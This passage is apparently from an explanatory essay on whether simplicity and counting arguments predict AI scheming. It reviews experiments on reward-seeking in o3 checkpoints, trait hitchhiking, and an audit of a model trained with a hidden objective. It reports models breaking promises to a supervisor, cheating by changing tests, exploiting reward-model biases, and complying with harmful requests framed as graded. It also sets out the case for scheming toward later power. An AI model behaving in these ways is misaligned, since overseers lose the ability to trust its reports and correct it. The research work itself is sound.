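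In the corridor example, suppose the weights for the coin and the end cell each have a prior variance of 1, and the training runs measure their sum with a precision of 100 (a variance of 0.01). The runs contain no information about how to divide the sum, so the true posterior variance of each weight is about 0.5. The best approximation that treats the weights as independent gives each a variance of about 0.01. With more data, the approximate variance approaches zero while the true variance never falls below 0.5, so the approximate posterior can keep narrowing even though the tie remains.

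The paper also tested its rewards by training the original model on them. The reward from the first round led to degenerate text such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxicity by having almost no content. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Yet the reward from one round had picked the trained model's completion in 76.0% of pairs, and the reward from five rounds in 75.2%. Rewards that explain existing outputs about equally well can therefore have very different effects when a model is trained on them.

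Neither project tested a simplicity prior, and *The Alignment Auditor* leaves a sparse prior to future work. The researchers also knew which property to look for, because they had trained the models to have it. Their methods can detect that a model now writes less toxic text, but this change in behaviour is not evidence that the model has low toxicity as a goal.

### The argument that unintended goals are simpler

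Some researchers use simplicity to predict the goals of models far more capable than these. Their main worry is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer and a model with the intended goal could earn the same training reward, so reward alone might not distinguish them.

Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), and Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), set out an argument that simplicity favours the schemer. It has four premises:

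1. Training produces a capable model with goals that it plans to achieve.
2. A model that pursues the intended goal directly needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
3. A schemer can earn a high reward with almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training serves them all.
4. Training favours simpler models, so it can favour a schemer with whichever of these goals is simplest.

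A goal is "simple" here if it takes little information to encode in the network. A very large set of alternative goals is likely to contain one simpler than the intended goal. A full comparison must also include the reasoning that links an unrelated goal to good behaviour in training. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to do this extra reasoning, so a preference for fast computation would count against schemers.

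The model's existing knowledge affects how much shorter the schemer's goal could be. In their 2019 paper on learned optimisation, Hubinger and colleagues discussed an infant who stubs a toe. The infant can define "avoid pain" directly from its senses, but would need to know about DNA and inheritance to define "increase my genetic fitness". Goals about immediate sensations therefore have a large advantage if a learner has to define its goal from raw inputs. That advantage may be smaller for a language model, which has read about DNA before reinforcement learning starts.

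### The cost of pointing to a concept

Let $W$ be everything the model has learned about the world and $R$ its goal. Up to small terms, the information needed to describe both is

$$K(W, R) \approx K(W) + K(R \mid W)$$

The last term is the length of the goal's description given the concepts the model already has. If two candidate models have the same knowledge, $K(W)$ cancels and only this term matters. A goal such as "prevent harm" might take thousands of bits to define from raw text, but very few if the network already has a concept of harm that the description can refer to.

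For example, suppose a model has about a million concepts, or $2^{20}$, so that a pointer to any one of them takes 20 bits. If a schemer's goal uses one concept and the intended goal combines three, the schemer's goal is 40 bits shorter. Carlsmith suspects that savings of this kind are small, and 40 bits is tiny compared with a network of billions of parameters. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, 40 bits favour the shorter goal by about a trillion to one, whatever the network's size. If each bit lowers the probability by only 10%, the odds are about 68 to 1. The argument therefore depends on how strongly training favours each bit saved, which nobody has measured for goals in a large language model.

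Some concepts may also take more bits to specify than others, because an efficient code gives shorter names to concepts that the model uses more often. If a model used one concept in a thousandth of its computations and another in a millionth, their names would take about 10 and 20 bits. A network may also represent a concept well enough to write about it, but not in a form that can guide its actions without further learning. In small agents, when goals had equally short descriptions, preferences between them could be predicted from how easily the network learned the relevant features. Something similar could be true of concepts in language models.

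Short pointers to concepts a model already represents weaken the argument for scheming, but they don't make the intended goal the default. A short pointer can also specify "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs in training. "Do what the user wants" and "do what the developer wants" each need one main concept too. Length will not reliably separate these goals unless the analyst knows how the particular model represents the grader, the user and the developer.

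### Counting goals

A second argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of possible goals rather than the length of the shortest one. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, in which training draws a model from a space that contains many more models of one kind than another, so the more numerous kind is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect the other. In Carlsmith's version, many goals could motivate scheming while relatively few would make a model behave well without scheming, so most models that earn a high reward are schemers.

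Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will almost always fail on new data. In the earlier experiments with seven yes-or-no inputs, $2^{64}$ functions fit all 64 training examples, but only about one in 220 billion of them is right on at least 58 of the other 64. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, good generalisation would be practically impossible, yet the trained networks generalised well on simple targets.

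They criticise the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to prefer any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Counting every conceivable long-term goal separately makes schemers numerous, while counting "schemer" and "non-schemer" as one possibility each gives even odds. The analyst chooses this division, much as they choose a description language.

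Hubinger replied that the argument should count programs or settings of a network's weights, not functions. The experiments with random weights found that this count already favours simple functions, so it does not predict that networks will always fail on new data. Hubinger's change corrects the form of the argument, but counting goals equally no longer supports it. The argument's defenders would have to show that schemers occupy more of the weight space that training reaches than non-schemers do.

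If goals are weighted by description length, such a count needs both the number of rival goals and their lengths. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits and each goal in a rival family takes 40. Each rival has about a millionth of the intended goal's weight, so the family needs $2^{20}$ members, or about a million, to match it. With a billion members, the family would be about 1,000 times as probable as the intended goal, even though the intended goal is shorter. But a billion rivals of 60 bits each would together have only about a thousandth of the intended goal's weight.

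Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the counting argument, in which scheming deserves substantial probability until we know more about training, simply because there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer. This version avoids a uniform prior, but it doesn't yield a calculated probability. Critics of the comparison with overfitting add that researchers spent decades finding architectures and training methods that generalise, so the success of those methods doesn't show that a similar problem with goals will be solved without effort.

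Belrose and Pope also doubt the first premise of the simplicity argument. They think behaviour comes first and a goal is often a description people apply to it afterwards. If a network doesn't store a goal in a separate place, we can learn little about what training will produce by comparing the lengths of possible goals. This resembles the earlier problem of dividing a policy into a planner and a reward. A better measure of length can't settle it, but experiments can at least test whether a model's choices depend on its beliefs about what some party wants.

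### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its grader and one that serves its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the model's beliefs about what each party wants. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader wants.

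Telling a model in the prompt that the grader prefers something works badly, because capable models may recognise that they are being tested. When asked to choose between a grader's preference and a user's, some models reasoned that the evaluators would want them to side with the user. The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that mentioned the preferences as facts but did not show any AI system acting on them.

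An early version of the method described only one party's preferences, and it failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favoured a particular coding style. It adopted the style after reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. The final method puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style $f$ and the user wants the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

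$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} P(f \mid \text{user wants } f)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure informative when a model already uses one style almost all the time.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did so and the extra training was too weak to reverse it.

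They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three neutral coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Results changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

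Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to succeed. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

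This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. It is also hard to reconcile with a prior based only on the length of a goal. Both checkpoints came from the same pretrained model, so they started with the same concepts of graders, users and developers. If the pointers to these concepts stayed roughly the same length, their lengths can't explain why the balance between the goals changed during the run. Reinforcement learning might have shortened the pointer to the grader, but then the analyst would need the training history to work out the prior.

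The method compares only the parties that the researchers chose, so some other target could influence the model more than any of them. It also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that does so to protect another goal. A schemer would get the same results on these tests as a model that pursued reward for its own sake, so the results don't favour either of the two explanations at the centre of the dispute over scheming.

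Results on other models are mixed. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by changing the tests. The average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in one trained model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the effect when comparing checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that it wasn't reward-seeking or that the documents had not changed its beliefs effectively. The o3 finding comes from a single run, so it's too early to conclude that training generally increases a model's focus on the grader.

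Even a model that seeks reward may do so only in some situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks. It still refused harmful requests in ordinary conversation, but sometimes complied when the researchers presented the request as a graded task with a visible grader. In an earlier experiment, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

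An analyst could call either outcome the simplest generalisation. In English, "behave badly" is shorter than "cheat when graded", which fits the result of training on insecure code but not the result of training on cheating in flawed tasks. But if the model already separates graded tasks from ordinary conversation, learning to "cheat when graded" may need only a small change to its weights. Such an explanation would be more convincing if the analyst had measured that separation before training and used it to predict the result.

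### Which strategies training spreads

Behaviour can become more common in training even if the reward does not target it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give each output a score $s$ for some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If the trait's definition stays fixed, its average level changes by

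$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The trait spreads if the outputs that training makes more probable tend to have it, whether or not it caused their success.

In the main example, a small language model answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt contained a hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints in training were correct at least half the time, the trained model followed nearly all the incorrect hints in the tests.

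For example, suppose that hints are right half the time and the model follows them in 20% of its answers. In the rest, it picks one of the other three options at random and is right one time in six. If a training step doubles the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 20% to 24.3%. Repeating the step would spread the habit further. "Follow the hint" earns only half the reward that "answer correctly" would, so a prior over rewards that fit optimal behaviour would exclude it. The habit spreads anyway because following the hint is right more often than the model's other answers at that point in training.

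The Price equation explains a change once $\omega$ is known, but it does not determine which traits will be correlated with reward. Soubki and colleagues calculated $\omega$ by comparing each checkpoint with the next, so the close match between their estimates and the measured changes confirms that the equation accounts for those changes, not that it could have predicted them before training.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently varied training even if it starts out very improbable.

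A simplified calculation shows why the variety of tasks could matter. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among $N$ kinds of task. Each update raises the log-odds of a trick that works only on that kind of task by 0.02, and the log-odds of a general strategy by 0.01. By the end, the general strategy's log-odds have risen by 10 and each trick's by $20/N$.

| Kinds of task | Change in odds, general strategy against a trick | Extra description length it could overcome |
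|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls by a factor of 22,000 | None |
| 2 | No change | None |
| 10 | Rises by a factor of 3,000 | 11.5 bits |
| 100 | Rises by a factor of 18,000 | 14.1 bits |

The last column assumes that each extra bit halves a strategy's initial probability. A longer strategy can therefore beat a shorter one if more of the training reinforces it. An analyst could call the general strategy simpler because one rule replaces 100 tricks, but must then compare it with all 100 together, not with each one separately.

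The calculation does not favour reward-seeking over every alternative, since doing what the user intends also works across many tasks, as does skill at arithmetic. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels helped because running to the end then earned less reward than collecting the coin. Developers can't use the same remedy against a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader, because no other behaviour would earn more reward from that grader on any training task. More varied tasks may rule out narrow tricks without showing whether the model is following the grader's judgement or the developers' intention.

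### An audit with a known answer

An attributed goal is hard to check when nobody knows the model's real goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training an objective into a model and asking other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

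The short description "do whatever reward models prefer" covers all 52 habits, so it correctly predicted the five that training did not reward, while a list of the 47 rewarded habits implies nothing about those five. If each habit took 20 bits to state, the list would take 940 bits, but the general objective needs only a reference to what the model had learned about reward models from the documents. To someone who had not read those documents, adding chocolate to recipes would seem unrelated to the model's other habits, and the general objective would be no shorter than the list.

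Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective by analysing the model's internals, searching its training data and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. No team ranked reward hypotheses by length, so the exercise did not test a simplicity prior. Because the researchers had deliberately reinforced the objective, the exercise is a good test of whether auditors can find a goal, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces one.
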